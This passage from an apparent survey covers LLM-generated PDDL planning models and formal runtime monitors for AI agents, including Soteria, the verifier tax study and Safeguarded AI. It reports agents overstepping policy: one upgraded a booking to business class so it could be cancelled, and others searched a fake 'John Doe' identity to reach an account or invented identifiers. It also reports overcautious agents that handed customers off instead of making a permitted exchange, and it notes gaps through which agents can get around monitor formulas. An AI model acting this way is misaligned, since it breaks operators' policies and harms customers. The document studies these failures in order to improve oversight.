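| A planner finds a plan | The file omits the connection between the pharmacy and room 1, so the robot cannot leave |
| The plan works in the real task | *Deliver* does not require the robot to be in the patient's room, so the robot "delivers" Ada's pack while still in the pharmacy |
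| The model means the same as the description | *Deliver* does not require a prescription, so the plan for Ada's own pack works, but so would a plan to bring her someone else's |

A computer can check whether PDDL parses and whether a planner can find a plan without any information about the setting being modelled, such as a hospital. To test whether the plan works, researchers run it in a simulator or check it against a human-written domain. Comparing meanings also requires a human-written reference, and it is harder because two PDDL models can look different and mean the same thing.

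The missing prescription rule is the most dangerous of these faults because nobody would notice it as long as every request was sensible. It would matter only when a request was wrong, for example if a nurse typed the wrong pack number.

### When a person supplies the domain

In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a person wrote the domain and GPT-4 wrote only the problem file, given one worked example from the same domain. The planner Fast Downward then had 200 seconds to find a plan. The test had 20 tasks in each of seven domains from past planning competitions.

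GPT-4 and the planner together solved 97 of the 140 tasks, counting any valid plan as a solution. GPT-4 solved 24 when it got a worked example and wrote the plans itself. The combined method solved every task in a domain about mixing cocktails and none in one about painting floor tiles. Without the worked example, the combined method solved no tasks. In one file written without an example, GPT-4 invented a predicate called *empty* and left out the fact that one block was on the table.

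*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied the strictest of the four tests to this kind of translation. The benchmark has 145,918 examples, each pairing an English description with a correct problem file, in three domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting tiles. The language model received the description and the domain, and a program compared the model's problem file with the correct one.

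The program turns each file into a graph in which facts link the objects they mention. It then adds to the goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached. In the hospital, for example, "Ada has pack 1" and "Ada has pack 1, which is prescribed for her" are the same goal if the starting facts include the prescription, because no action changes prescriptions. Two files are equivalent if some one-to-one matching of their objects makes the graphs identical. Zuo and colleagues proved that this procedure is correct for their definition of equivalence, but they had to devise an efficient way to complete the goals for each domain separately.

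Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1 percent parsed and 94.4 percent led to a plan, but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. The highest score, 34.2 percent, came from a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that the team had fine-tuned for the task. Dantas and colleagues quote these two figures. Counting every file that led to a plan as a success would have greatly overstated GPT-4o's accuracy.

The low scores somewhat exaggerate how badly the models misread the descriptions. Many files declared object types that the domain did not have, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. The models seemed to be writing for versions of these domains in their training data rather than the one in the prompt. This could also cause errors for a hospital, whose delivery domain may closely resemble a published one but differ in an important rule.

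Training on examples can help a lot. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write problem files for 13 competition domains in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*. Before training, the planner could solve only 9.7 percent of the files that Llama 3.1 8B wrote and that parsed. Training raised this to 80.1 percent. Adding a loop that repaired faulty files using error messages from the validator and planner raised it only to 80.7 percent.

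Such a loop stops once the planner finds a plan, so it does not show that the files match the description. If the planner cannot find a route to room 1, the simplest repair is to add a connection from the pharmacy. That is right if the language model left out the corridor, but wrong if the door is locked.

### Goals that the domain cannot express

Language models do better when they have to translate only the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, all of the company Filuta AI, studied this for video game testing in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026). In their setting, an expert writes the domain once and can use it for hundreds of tests, the game supplies the starting facts, and a tester only has to state the goal.

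Employees of the company wrote 90 goals for eight domains. More than half of the goals came from people who had never modelled anything in PDDL and had not seen the domains. The domains could express only 45 of the 90. For the other 45, the correct response was to say that the goal could not be expressed.

Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2025, gave the right response for 92 to 96 percent of the goals. But each also wrote a PDDL goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals. In the hospital, a model might turn "make sure Ada is not in pain" into `(delivered pack1 ada)`, because the domain has no predicate for pain. The planner would then find a valid plan for delivering the pack, which nobody had asked for.

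An earlier prompt led to many more of these false translations. Balyo and colleagues reduced them by explaining in the prompt why a goal might be inexpressible. Because they refined the prompt through trial runs, the same models might do worse in a new setting. They also accepted any refusal of an inexpressible goal as correct, without checking whether the stated reason made sense.

### Writing the whole domain

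In 2023, Lin Guan and colleagues had a language model write whole domains, one action at a time. A syntax checker returned errors to the model, and people gave feedback on the result. This help improved the domains, so the study does not show what a language model can do alone.

*Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, by Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, later compared three automatic methods on about 100 domains, using nine language models. On average, between 32 and 65 percent of the domains parsed at the first attempt, depending on the method, and writing the whole domain in one go did worst. After up to three rounds of correction with a syntax checker, the averages rose to between 87 and 93 percent.

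The actions' preconditions and effects were less accurate. Tantakoun and colleagues scored them on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises missing and extra conditions. The three methods averaged 57 to 64 for preconditions and 61 to 70 for effects. Preconditions probably scored lower because people usually say what an action does and leave its conditions implicit. "The robot gives the patient the pack" states the effect but leaves out that the robot has to be in the patient's room. The score also penalises a sensible model that differs from the reference, so it is a rough measure of meaning. More rounds of syntax correction made the domains worse overall.

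### PDDLCoder

Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, built an agent that works on PDDL files much as a coding agent works on a program. It receives English descriptions of the domain and the problem, and a list of action names with the fewest parameters needed to carry them out. It does not receive any predicates, preconditions or effects. It can take up to 50 steps and chooses a tool at each one:

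- File tools create, read and edit the domain and problem files. The editing tool runs VAL's parser on every change and rejects any that contains a syntax error.
- A planning tool runs Fast Downward for up to a minute. If the planner finds that no plan exists, the tool reports details such as how many facts and actions are reachable.
- A review tool gives the plan to a second language-model agent, the PlanAgent, which looks for steps that break the stated or implied rules of the task.

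The PlanAgent is given the English descriptions but not the PDDL files, so it has to judge whether the plan makes sense in the task itself. This matters in the Ring and Peg domain, where a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs. Language models often write plans that take a ring from underneath another. If the domain lacks a rule against this, the planner allows the move, and the error shows only when the plan is compared with how physical rings behave.

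The team also created a benchmark, NL-pddlgym, with 711 problems in 23 domains. Each problem has a simulator, and a plan succeeds only if every action can be carried out and the goal is true at the end. The agent gets no feedback from the simulator while it works. The test used 106 problems in four domains, with plans of 2 to 557 steps. In the main comparison, every method used the language model DeepSeek v4 Flash.

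| Method | No valid PDDL | No plan found | Plan fails in the simulator | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| NL2Plan (writes PDDL in fixed stages) | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| VML_PDDL (writes several versions and refines them) | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 |
| Direct planning with written reasoning | – | – | 27 | 79 |
| Direct planning with self-correction | – | – | 32 | 74 |

PDDLCoder solved 89.6 percent of the problems, compared with 45.3 percent for the better of the two earlier PDDL-writing methods and 74.5 percent for the better form of direct planning. Laule and colleagues had to adapt the earlier methods to their benchmark. They also ran every setting only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

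Three of the four test domains, Elevator, Satellite and the Tower of Hanoi, are well known, and the language model's training data probably included PDDL versions of them. The team created the fourth, Ring and Peg. In that domain, PDDLCoder solved 28 of 30 problems and each of the earlier PDDL-writing methods solved 10, but direct planning with written reasoning solved 29. PDDLCoder's overall lead over direct planning came mainly from Satellite, where it solved 34 of 36 problems and direct planning solved 20. Direct planning with written reasoning also failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest problem in the test.

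Laule and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without the PlanAgent, the number of solved problems fell from 95 to 73 overall and from 28 to 12 in Ring and Peg. It rose from 15 to 17 in the Tower of Hanoi, so the reviews may not always help. With only the file tools, the agent solved 68 problems. With all the tools but a fixed order for using them, it solved only 60. This suggests that letting the agent choose its next step helps, though the two versions had different budgets.

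The choice of language model mattered even more. The system solved 65 problems with Gemma 4 31B and 56 with gpt-oss-120b. It solved none with Llama 4 Scout, because the model rarely produced valid PDDL and often repeated the same rejected edit until it ran out of steps. Gemma wrote valid PDDL for 92.5 percent of the problems, but its reviews often missed faults in the plans, and 31 plans failed in the simulator. The system's reliability therefore depends on a language model detecting plans that make no sense, which no formal method guarantees.

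Some of PDDLCoder's failures may have come from the test itself. The simulator expects particular action names and parameters, so another language-model agent translates each plan before the simulator runs it. When Laule and colleagues gave this agent correct plans, 98.1 percent of the translations worked.

The PDDLCoder paper does not claim that the generated domains mean the same as the reference domains. Its descriptions are deliberately vague enough to allow several valid models. This may not matter to someone who needs a single plan. But a hospital would reuse its domain every day, and a domain that gives a good plan for today's deliveries may lack a rule needed for tomorrow's.

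### Missing preconditions

*ALPSBench*, by Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues, tested nine language models on 24 new domains, written by hand so that the models could not rely on remembered ones. The models received descriptions of the object types and predicates and had to write the actions. None of the models was newer than 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

The team tested whether the language model's domain was equivalent to the reference domain by comparing their plans. For each of two problems, a planner generated up to 100 plans from the model's domain, and VAL checked them against the reference domain. The team then checked plans from the reference domain against the model's domain in the same way. They counted the domains as equivalent if every plan was valid in both. This is strong evidence but not proof, because the plans may never reach a situation in which the domains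 differ.

GPT-5-mini had the best result, with five of the 16 easy and medium domains passing this test. Most of the files did parse, however. When a model could revise earlier actions as it wrote new ones, an average of 94 percent of files parsed for easy domains and 89 percent for medium ones.

The other eight domains used more advanced features of PDDL that the planner for this test did not support, so the team took one plan from each version of the domain, generated and reference, and checked it against the other version for 32 problems. For the best model, both plans were valid in 34 percent of cases. Across all the models, the most common disagreement was that the reference plan was valid in the generated domain, but the plan from the generated domain was invalid in the reference. In these cases the generated domain was too permissive, typically because an action lacked a precondition.

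A missing precondition makes planning easier, so a repair loop that checks only whether the PDDL parses and a planner can find a plan will not detect it. Similarly, a specification that requires too little will not cause a proof to fail. The problem is especially serious in planning because modellers often write safety rules as preconditions.

Language models cannot yet reliably find these gaps afterwards. *ALPSBench* planted faults in actions from eight of its domains and questioned the same nine models about them. On yes-or-no questions, the models missed 12 percent of the faults and wrongly flagged 29 percent of the correct actions. They were worse at identifying removed conditions than added ones. When the models also had to name the exact condition responsible, without a hint about the kind of fault, their average score was 58 percent and the best was 75 percent.

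*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) tested newer models on domains in which preconditions and effects had been added or removed at random. It used some test plans that must work and others that must fail at a particular step. Plans that must fail can reveal a missing precondition. In the hospital example, one such plan would bring Ada a pack prescribed for somebody else, and it should fail at the delivery.

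An existing algorithm finds the smallest set of changes that makes a domain pass every test. But it ignores the meaning of the names in the domain, so it may block a bad delivery with an irrelevant condition. Its repairs scored 0.49 for agreement with the original domain, on a scale from 0 to 1. GLM 5.2, the best language model, scored 0.87 without being given the tests. However, its repaired domains passed only 82 percent of the tests on average, and 6 percent in one domain. Among models that were given the tests, the best pass rate was 92 percent.

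Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher conclude that this is not enough for reliable automatic repair. The two approaches have complementary strengths, so it would make sense to have a language model propose meaningful repairs and the algorithm enforce the tests. Somebody would still have to think of the dangerous plans and write them down.

### Planning without a planner

If language models can plan well enough themselves, having them write PDDL may be unnecessary. For years the evidence suggested they could not. GPT-4, for example, solved 24 of 140 tasks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with a 2026 model) found that language models had caught up with the best planners on some demanding problems.

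The tests used 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, and some tasks needed more than 1,000 steps. The language models received the PDDL files and had to write a plan without tools. VAL checked the plans. In a second version of each task, random strings replaced all the names, so that a model could not guess what an action does from a word like "drive". The renaming has no effect on an ordinary planner.

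| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

In its reasoning, Gemini identified four of the disguised domains from their structure alone, so training data may have helped it on those. In the four it did not identify, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with normal names. Memory of familiar domains therefore cannot explain most of its success.

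The comparison gave each planner a single processor core, 8 GiB of memory and 30 minutes per task, while the language models ran on large clusters of specialised chips and used far more energy. Gemini's advantage depended on the domain. It solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, where the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 in Rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Any valid plan counted as a solution in all the tasks. Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a clear advantage when the plan has to be the shortest one.

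Other tests of direct planning gave less favourable results. The study that trained small models to write problem files also tested larger models on producing plans directly. GPT-5.2 solved 42 percent of the logistics tasks and 6 percent of the Blocksworld tasks with disguised names. Claude 4.6 solved 56 and 61 percent, respectively. The small trained model, which used Fast Downward to search for plans, solved 78 and 87 percent. The researchers caution that the comparison is not like-for-like, because only their own method used a planner.

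The 6 percent for GPT-5.2 is surprising because GPT-5 solved 12 of the 45 disguised Blocksworld tasks (27 percent) in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, and those tasks were generally much larger. Differences in the prompts, the settings and the way names were disguised may have mattered as much as the difference between the models.

*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model plans better if it can try out actions one at a time. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively cheap model, had 180 seconds for each of 102 Blocksworld tasks. In one setting, it wrote complete plans and started over whenever a plan was invalid. In the other, it chose one action at a time, saw the resulting state, and could go back to the start at any time.

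The model solved 68 tasks when it planned step by step and 65 when it wrote complete plans, while Fast Downward solved 87. The step-by-step method used 5.7 times as many tokens per solved task as writing complete plans. Göbel and colleagues suggest that the simulator's feedback is less useful than a compiler error or a failed test. The simulator shows what an action changed, but the model has to estimate whether it is getting closer to the goal. The study tested one small model on one domain in a single run, so it is weak evidence about stronger models.

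### What is lost without an explicit model

The results from Corrêa and colleagues suggest that a language model can replace the planner's search, but they do not show that it can plan without PDDL. Their models read a complete domain that a person had written, and VAL used the same domain to reject invalid plans. An invalid plan therefore only wastes time, like a proof attempt that a sound checker rejects.

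Without such a domain, an automatic checker has no rules to apply. In the PDDLCoder test, direct planning from English with written reasoning produced 79 good plans and failed on the other 27 attempts. The researchers could tell which plans were good because they had a simulator. A hospital without one would have to have someone read every plan, or find the errors when the robot failed.

An explicit domain can also help establish that no plan exists. Given enough time and memory, some planners can search all the possibilities in a basic PDDL model and report that none reaches the goal. A language model can also report that a task is impossible, but without such a search to support it. In the step-by-step study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up on six tasks it classified as impossible, but solved four of them when it wrote complete plans instead. This matters if a nurse asks for a delivery that would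 break a safety rule, because the right answer is that the robot can't do it.

These advantages disappear if the same language model writes the domain and nobody reviews it. PDDLCoder's nine failed plans came from a planner that had followed the agent's own files, so VAL would have accepted them when checking against those files. A high-assurance system has to check plans against a domain that a person has reviewed. People can review the rules for prescriptions and corridors once and apply them to every later plan, whether a planner or a language model produces it. Balyo and colleagues divide the work this way, with an expert writing the domain and language models translating only the goals. Their success rates were among the highest, but the expert still has to do most of the modelling.

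## Customer-service agents under formal rules: the Soteria system

Rules that a person has reviewed once can also govern an AI agent that serves an airline's customers. The agent acts by calling tools, which are functions such as "look up a reservation" or "cancel a reservation", and the airline already has a written policy on when the agent may use them. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) turns such a policy into formulas. For each request, a language model writes a plan, and the system checks it against the formulas before the agent calls any tool. A monitor then checks each call as the agent makes it.

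### A cancellation rule as a formula

The airline's policy forbids cancelling a reservation once the passenger has flown part of it. The cancellation tool does not enforce this and will cancel any reservation. The agent therefore has to call another tool first, which returns "true" if nobody has flown any of the flights. In simplified notation, the rule is

∀c: Cancel. ∃d: NoFlown. d ≺ c ∧ d.reservation = c.reservation ∧ d.result = true

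The formula applies to the trace, the list of the agent's tool calls with their inputs and results. For every call c that cancels a reservation, the trace must contain an earlier call d that checked the same reservation and returned "true". The sign ≺ means "comes before".

Some rules also restrict where a value may come from. For example, a refund amount must come from the reservation record, so the agent can't make one up. Each tool has a contract, which resembles the preconditions and effects of an action in PDDL. A payment tool's contract might require that the amount be positive and that the tool return a confirmation number.

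### A plan with a missing check

Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel reservation RES123, and the policy allows this only within 24 hours of booking. A language model might write the following plan, shown here in simplified form:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = Get-Reservation(RES123)       -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = Hours-Between(resv.booked, now) -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                          -> DO_CANCEL
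              otherwise                             -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    Cancel(RES123)                        -> DONE
```

Each name on the left is a state, and each arrow is a transition to the next state. The conditions at CHECK_RULES are guards, which determine the transition the agent may take. This plan can branch on what a tool returns, unlike the plans that VAL checks for basic PDDL, which are fixed lists of actions.

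Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, the programming language with a built-in verifier. For each state s, it works out a formula Σ(s) that describes everything known at that point, based on the guards passed so far and the contracts of the tools already called. Dafny then has to establish three things:

- **Every tool call meets its precondition.** If guard g leads to a call with inputs v, and the tool's precondition is P, then Σ(s) ∧ g must imply P(v).
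- **The plan cannot get stuck.** At every state with guards g₁ to gₙ, Σ(s) must imply g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ, so that at least one transition is open. CHECK_RULES passes because a booking is either at most 24 hours old or older. Every state must also be reachable.
- **Every path obeys the policy.** For this check, Soteria adds a log for each tool that the rules mention. The logs exist only in the proof and record the step number, inputs and result of every call.

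The plan above fails the policy check. On the path to DONE, the log of cancellations has one entry and the log of flown-status checks has none, so the call d that the formula requires doesn't exist. The path to NOT_PERMITTED passes because it cancels nothing. Dafny reports the failure, and Soteria gives the language model the rule that the plan broke so that it can repair the plan before the agent does anything to the reservation.

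These proofs are feasible because the plans are short and contain no cycles. He and colleagues also gave the language model a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling and refunding. A larger plan can use a sub-plan like a tool, relying only on the sub-plan's contract. With GPT-5.4-mini and up to eight retries, 65 of 68 airline plans passed verification with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it. The library also reduced the median plan size from 11 states to 8.

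The proofs assume that the contracts describe the tools correctly. If a tool returns something that its contract rules out, Soteria stops the task because the proof no longer applies.

### Blocking a call

In Soteria's normal mode, the agent can depart from the verified plan. The language model that carries out the task sees the remaining steps as a flowchart, but it may call any tool. This freedom is useful if the customer also asks about a second reservation, which the plan does not mention. It also lets the agent skip a step, so the monitor has to check every call.

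Suppose the agent looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor adds the proposed call to the trace and evaluates the formula. It finds no flown-status check, blocks the call and returns a message that names the missing step. The agent then calls the flown-status tool. The monitor allows the next cancellation attempt if the result is "true" and keeps blocking the cancellation if it is "false".

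The monitor only has to go through a short list of calls, much as VAL goes through a finished plan, so it doesn't need a theorem prover and works even if the plan failed verification. In that case, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent about the rules it could not prove.

Rules that require a later action are harder to enforce. In file tasks, for example, the agent must read a file back after writing it. Soteria can reject a plan that omits the read, and the monitor checks at the end whether the read took place. But the monitor can only block calls, not force the agent to make one, so compliance still depends on the agent.

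### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. They added 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs, choosing ones that involve files, documents and a computer terminal. They compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and with three existing safeguards. NeMo Guardrails has a language model judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check calls against fixed rules. Every agent received the policy in English.

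Soteria's agents never broke a formalised rule with any of the four language models, a conformance of 100 percent. No other method exceeded 93 percent. He and colleagues counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. By this measure, Soteria beat the best alternative by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the benchmark. The smallest gain was two tasks out of 43.

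The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. For the unguarded agent, the figure in brackets is the percentage completed without breaking a rule.

| Model | Airline, unguarded | Airline, Soteria | Retail, unguarded | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, unguarded | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0 (34.0) | 60.0 | 27.2 (20.2) | 35.1 | 11.6 (2.3) | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0 (28.0) | 62.0 | 37.7 (34.2) | 45.6 | 14.0 (2.3) | 16.3 |
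| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0 (30.0) | 70.0 | 38.6 (31.6) | 56.1 | 16.3 (4.7) | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0 (52.0) | 88.0 | 53.5 (46.5) | 90.4 | 30.2 (11.6) | 18.6 |

Part of Soteria's advantage comes from the strict definition of success. On the airline tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Soteria scored 40 points higher than the unguarded agent by that definition, but its task completion rate was only 12 points higher. On Toolathlon, both Claude models completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it.

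The largest gain, for Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks, came more from reducing excessive caution than from preventing broken rules. In one task, the unguarded agent made eleven calls to identify the customer, the order and the product, then handed the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. In tasks that called for a change, the agent made the kind the customer needed 57 percent of the time without Soteria's plan and every time with it. The models ran at low reasoning effort where they had such a setting, so a higher setting might have reduced the problem without a formal plan.

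High conformance alone is weak evidence of usefulness. With GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec reached 93 percent conformance on Toolathlon but completed only one task, and it broke a rule while completing it.

### How much the plan contributes

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks without a violation, followed by the percentage of successes.

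| Version | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74 / 44 | 54 / 32 |
| With verification | 80 / 46 | 56 / 32 |
| With verification and sub-plans | 80 / 50 | 58 / 38 |
| With the monitor as well | 100 / 60 | 100 / 62 |

Most of the improvement came from the monitor. Verifying the plan changed little by itself, probably because the agent could still depart from it. The study did not test the monitor without a verified plan, so it doesn't show how much the plan adds once a monitor is in place.

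AgentSpec is only roughly comparable to Soteria because it checks calls against rules but has no plan. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent successes and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, with overlapping 95 percent confidence intervals. Soteria had three planning retries in these runs instead of the usual eight. Its advantage in conformance was clearer, with 100 percent compared with AgentSpec's 91.2 percent.

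Other evidence suggests that agents do benefit from planning before they act. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) described tasks to language models in English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. The best system solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks when it had to write a complete plan, but no agent solved more than 40 percent when acting one step at a time.

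The step-by-step format did not put agents at a disadvantage, because they could have requested the full task description, written a complete plan and then carried it out. Instead, they changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed runs ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small, older model, so current models may do better.

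Planning also costs money. Soteria writes a new plan whenever the customer sends a message, so airline and retail tasks cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as with an unguarded agent. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 instead of $0.32. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and there Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded agent with all four models, partly because the agent wasted fewer steps. The monitor added almost no time.

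### What the 98 formulas leave out

The 100 percent result means that the agents obeyed the formulas that He and colleagues had written: 24 for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon. A language model drafted the formulas from the policies and the tool descriptions. The researchers then went through each policy clause by clause and made sure that each rule about changing data that could be enforced by looking at tool calls was covered by at least one formula.

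This took a few hours per benchmark, mostly for reading the policy and checking the drafts. It was much quicker than specifying seL4 because somebody had already decided the policy, and each rule concerned only a few calls. The manual check was still necessary, given how often language models got the meaning wrong on the *Planetarium* benchmark.

He and colleagues also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The study measures conformance with the same formulas the monitor enforces, so a formula that is too weak doesn't lower Soteria's score.

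Some of the published formulas appear to be too weak. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The compensation formula accepts either amount regardless of what happened to the flight, so an agent could pay a couple $200 for a delay instead of $100 and still satisfy the formula. Another formula allows the agent to cancel any insured booking, but a longer example plan in the same paper also requires the reason to be health or weather.

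A third gap involves working around the policy. In one run without safeguards, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The policy lets customers cancel business bookings, so the agent upgraded one of the reservations to business class and then cancelled it. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy does not permit.

None of the 24 airline formulas forbids upgrading a reservation to make it cancellable. If the agent checks the flown status and looks up the reservation again after the upgrade, the record shows "business" and the cancellation formula is satisfied. The benchmark gave the run full credit based on the final state of the database, so its designers may have considered the upgrade acceptable. Dafny cannot settle this disagreement because it is about what the airline wants.

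The formulas cannot check other rules because the trace contains only tool calls, not the conversation. To identify a retail customer, the agent calls a tool that finds an account by email address, or by name and postcode. The formulas require one of these calls before any change to an order, but they do not check whether the customer supplied the details or agreed to the change. The reason for a cancellation must be "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake", but the agent could enter either one regardless of what the customer said.

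### Why another study found almost no safe successes

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. The result they consider most consequential seems to contradict Soteria's. In a study of customer-service agents, a checker blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. They call this gap the verifier tax, and suggest that a blocked agent looks for another unsafe way to reach its goal. They give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one study that nobody has replicated.

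That study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), used an earlier version of the same airline and retail benchmark. Its results do not support the idea that blocking caused the low success rate. The agents safely completed 0 to 2.6 percent of tasks without a checker and 0 to 5.3 percent with one. Sah and colleagues themselves use "verifier tax" for the extra work that checking requires. Their agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with a checker as without.

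Most of the difference between the two studies exists before any enforcement. The unguarded agents in the Soteria study completed between 20 and 52 percent of the airline and retail tasks without breaking a formalised rule. One likely reason for the difference is that Sah and colleagues used two small open-weight models, which completed at most 29 percent of the tasks even when unsafe successes were counted.

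The studies also define a violation differently. Sah and colleagues found that their larger model made up identifiers in 93.7 percent of its retail runs. In one case, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got access to an account. That search would count as valid identification under Soteria's retail formulas, because the trace contains the required call. Sah and colleagues also counted any irreversible change made without the customer's explicit confirmation as a violation, but Soteria's formulas do not cover this. Soteria's 100 percent and the other study's under 5 percent therefore measure compliance with different rules.

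The way the safeguards work may explain some of the remaining difference. In the study by Sah and colleagues, the checker was the same small language model as the agent, with different instructions. It could reject and criticise an action, but the agent had to find its own alternative and usually failed. Soteria's monitor instead evaluates fixed formulas, and the plan shows the agent what to do next.

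Dantas and colleagues argue that effective enforcement needs rules about whole plans, checks that identifiers are genuine, and a safe way to replan after a violation. Soteria checks whole plans and gives the agent guidance after a block. It only partly checks identifiers, because it compares them with earlier tool results but not with what the customer said.

Agent-C, another system in the review, also shows that enforcement does not have to reduce success. Agent-C steers the language model towards a tool call that the rules allow while the model is writing it. With GPT-5, conformance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and task completion rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent.

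### Other ways to check an agent

Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, although most monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. One system in their review, ProbGuard, uses past runs to estimate how likely the current situation is to lead to a violation. In driving scenarios, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. But it needs records of earlier runs in the same setting, and it provides probabilities instead of guarantees.

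If developers set an agent's workflow in advance, a program can check all of it before anyone uses it. AgentProof does this for workflows built with four common toolkits. Of 18 workflows it examined, 27 percent had structural defects and 55 percent violated a rule about human approval. The check took less than a second, even for workflows with 5,000 steps. It does not apply to agents that decide what to do as they go along, and according to Dantas and colleagues, most agents in use work this way.

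Companies may rely on safeguards that provide no formal proof. Meta, for example, uses LlamaFirewall, which checks an agent's input for malicious instructions, its reasoning for signs that it has abandoned its task, and the code it writes. On a benchmark of attacks, it reduced the attacks' success rate by 90 percent, to 1.75 percent. The review does not cover companies' proprietary systems, so it cannot show how many use formal rules.

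### What a service desk provides

Soteria depends on conditions that are easier to meet at an airline or a shop than in most other settings where people might use an agent.

An airline's agent has a fixed list of tools, and each does one narrow job, such as cancelling a reservation, so a short contract can describe it. But Toolathlon's terminal tool runs any command the agent types, and the formulas can only search the command for suspicious text. The formula against destructive deletion looks for phrases such as `rm -rf`, so it would allow `find . -delete`, which also empties a folder. Another formula blocks any command that contains both "rm" and the extension of a common document type. Taken literally, it would stop the agent from reading a file called `form.docx`, because "form" contains "rm".

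An airline has a written policy that determines when customers may cancel and how much compensation they get, whereas the Toolathlon formulas are mostly general precautions, such as looking at a folder before writing to it. An agent can obey all of them and still put the wrong numbers in a spreadsheet. Soteria's success rate on the Toolathlon tasks never exceeded 18.6 percent, even though its agents broke no rules.

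Finally, the airline's database records the outcome, so the benchmark can check after each task whether the right reservation has been cancelled. By contrast, a shop owner might ask an agent to find out why sales fell last spring and do something about it. The agent might write programs, email suppliers or change prices, and nobody has written down which of these the owner would object to. If sales then recover, the shop's database will record the recovery, but not whether the agent caused it.

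## The Safeguarded AI programme: modelling the world for general-purpose AI

An airline can write down what its agent may do because the agent has only a few tools. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes comparable guarantees for AI systems that act in the open world, including systems more capable than people. Its 17 co-authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

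The design has three parts. A world model predicts what would happen if people acted on the AI's output. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then tries to prove that the output meets the specification in the world model, or at least to establish a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Output without such a guarantee is blocked.

The infusion pump had the same three parts, under the names environment model, specification and model checker. The difference is in how much the world model has to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to include every future effect of the AI that bears on the specification. A second document, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), gives an example of what such a specification might look like. With the notation simplified, it is

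P(∃v: harmed(v, AI acts) ∧ ¬harmed(v, AI does nothing)) < 10⁻⁴

Here v stands for any person. The world model has to simulate each situation twice, once with the AI's controller and once with a controller that does nothing. The chance that someone is harmed only in the first simulation must be below one in ten thousand. An AI that never acts satisfies this formula, so the plan also requires a specification of success at the task. Somebody also has to define *harmed* in terms of the model's variables, so the model must contain whatever the harm depends on.

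### Proving the output safe instead of the network

The verifier checks only the output, such as a delivery plan or a program, so it can be used even if nobody understands the neural network that produced that output.

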